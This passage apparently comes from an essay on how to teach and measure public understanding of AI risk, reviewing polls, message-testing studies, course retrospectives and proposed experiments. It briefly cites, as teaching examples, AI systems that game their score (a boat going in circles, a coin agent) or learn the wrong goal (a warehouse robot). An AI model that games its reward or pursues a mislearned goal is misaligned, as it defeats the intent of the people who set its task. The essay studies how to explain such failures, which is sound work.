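Before the event, people's familiarity with the subject had no clear relation to their estimates. Afterwards, those who had been more familiar with it gave lower estimates, the reverse of the pattern among Field's AI experts. The two samples may not be comparable, because nearly everyone in the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried. Still, if learning about the subject reliably made people more worried, the more familiar attendees should have arrived with higher estimates.

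An example can persuade people who don't understand it and fail to persuade people who do. Suppose two people hear about the boat that goes round in circles. One raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 70 percent because a burning boat sounds alarming, but she can't explain what was wrong with the score. The other explains the mistake exactly and sees how a council's pothole program could repeat it, but she stays at 30 percent because she expects people to notice in time. Anyone who looked only at their estimates would conclude that the story had worked only on the first person.

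In an informal poll, about 500 Americans each estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. Ten of the arguments were about danger. The eleventh, a control, argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. They may have meant that it was a good argument about music, or they may not have read it closely. The pollsters asked people whether they understood the argument, but had no way to check their answers.

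The arguments about danger raised the average estimate by only 1.3 percentage points. About 20 percent of participants raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the rest kept them the same. In an earlier, smaller round, where the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. One likely reason is that it gave the typical expert's estimate as around 5 percent, which was lower than many participants' own. A careful reader who took it seriously could reasonably have become less worried, so a drop in a participant's estimate can be a sign that they understood the argument.

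Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI that covered six themes. They showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. A vivid message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real also did badly, so vividness alone isn't enough to persuade people.

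These results matter to campaigners, who want people to sign a petition or write to a politician, but they are of little use for deciding how to teach AI risk. A message about jobs may get people to act without teaching them anything about how AI systems go wrong, and an explanation of the coin agent could teach them a lot even if it is too dull to make them act.

The same problem arises with experts. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductory readings on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them, and how informative they found them. They preferred technical readings by other machine-learning researchers and disliked philosophical ones. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A reader pointed out that the series barely mentions the problem of making AI do what people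 want, so the researchers may have agreed with it because it largely avoids the controversial part.

### What courses measure

A course gives people more time to understand the subject than a message or a talk, but organisers seldom test whether people understand it. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a public course on the responsible use of AI. Participants rated their own understanding out of 10 before and after the course. The average rose from about 4.1 to 6.3 in one group of 12, and from 4.2 to 5.9 in another of 18. Most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate. These ratings show that participants felt they had learned something, but people may also feel that way after hearing a simple story with a clear moral.

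BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, assesses the projects its participants produce. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reports that half of the participants in the June course completed a project, up from 36 percent in the March course. Assessors rated 56 percent of submitted projects as high quality, up from 42 percent. If each person who finished submitted one project, about 28 percent of participants produced a high-quality project, compared with 15 percent in March.

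A good project is better evidence of understanding than a high self-rating. But the participants chose to take the course, and some could probably have done good work before it began. The figures also can't show which examples helped, because the course as a whole changed between March and June and nobody assigned participants to different readings.

### Using existing materials to test the predictions

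Researchers could easily test several of the predictions with the Waso scenarios, because each failure mode has two. In one scenario, a lawyer copies Waso's legal research into court filings without checking it. In the other, a poetry teacher sends students Waso's comments on their poems without reading them. The settings differ, but in both someone passes on the chatbot's work unchecked, and the experts accepted the researchers' explanation of both.

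Participants could read about the lawyer, including what went wrong. A week later, as in the experiment designed to test all six predictions, they would read only that a teacher uses Waso to give feedback on poems, and then say what could go wrong. About 20 of the original participants have already answered that question without reading about the lawyer, and their answers give a rough idea of how many people think of the problem unaided. A proper test would need a larger comparison group, recruited at the same time.

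If the people who had read about the lawyer did no better, that would support the prediction that newcomers miss a familiar mechanism in a new setting. If they worried about invented court cases in a poetry class, they would be carrying over a detail specific to the lawyer's story. Adding a third scenario of the same kind would let some participants compare two cases before facing the new one.

Organisers of public events could run an even easier test. After asking for people's estimates, they could describe the warehouse robot that learned to fetch boxes with red tape, and ask what might happen in a new warehouse and why. The answers would show whether the people who had become more worried could also recognise a system that had learned the wrong goal. To find out whether the event had taught them this, the organisers would have to ask half the audience before the event and the other half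 afterwards.
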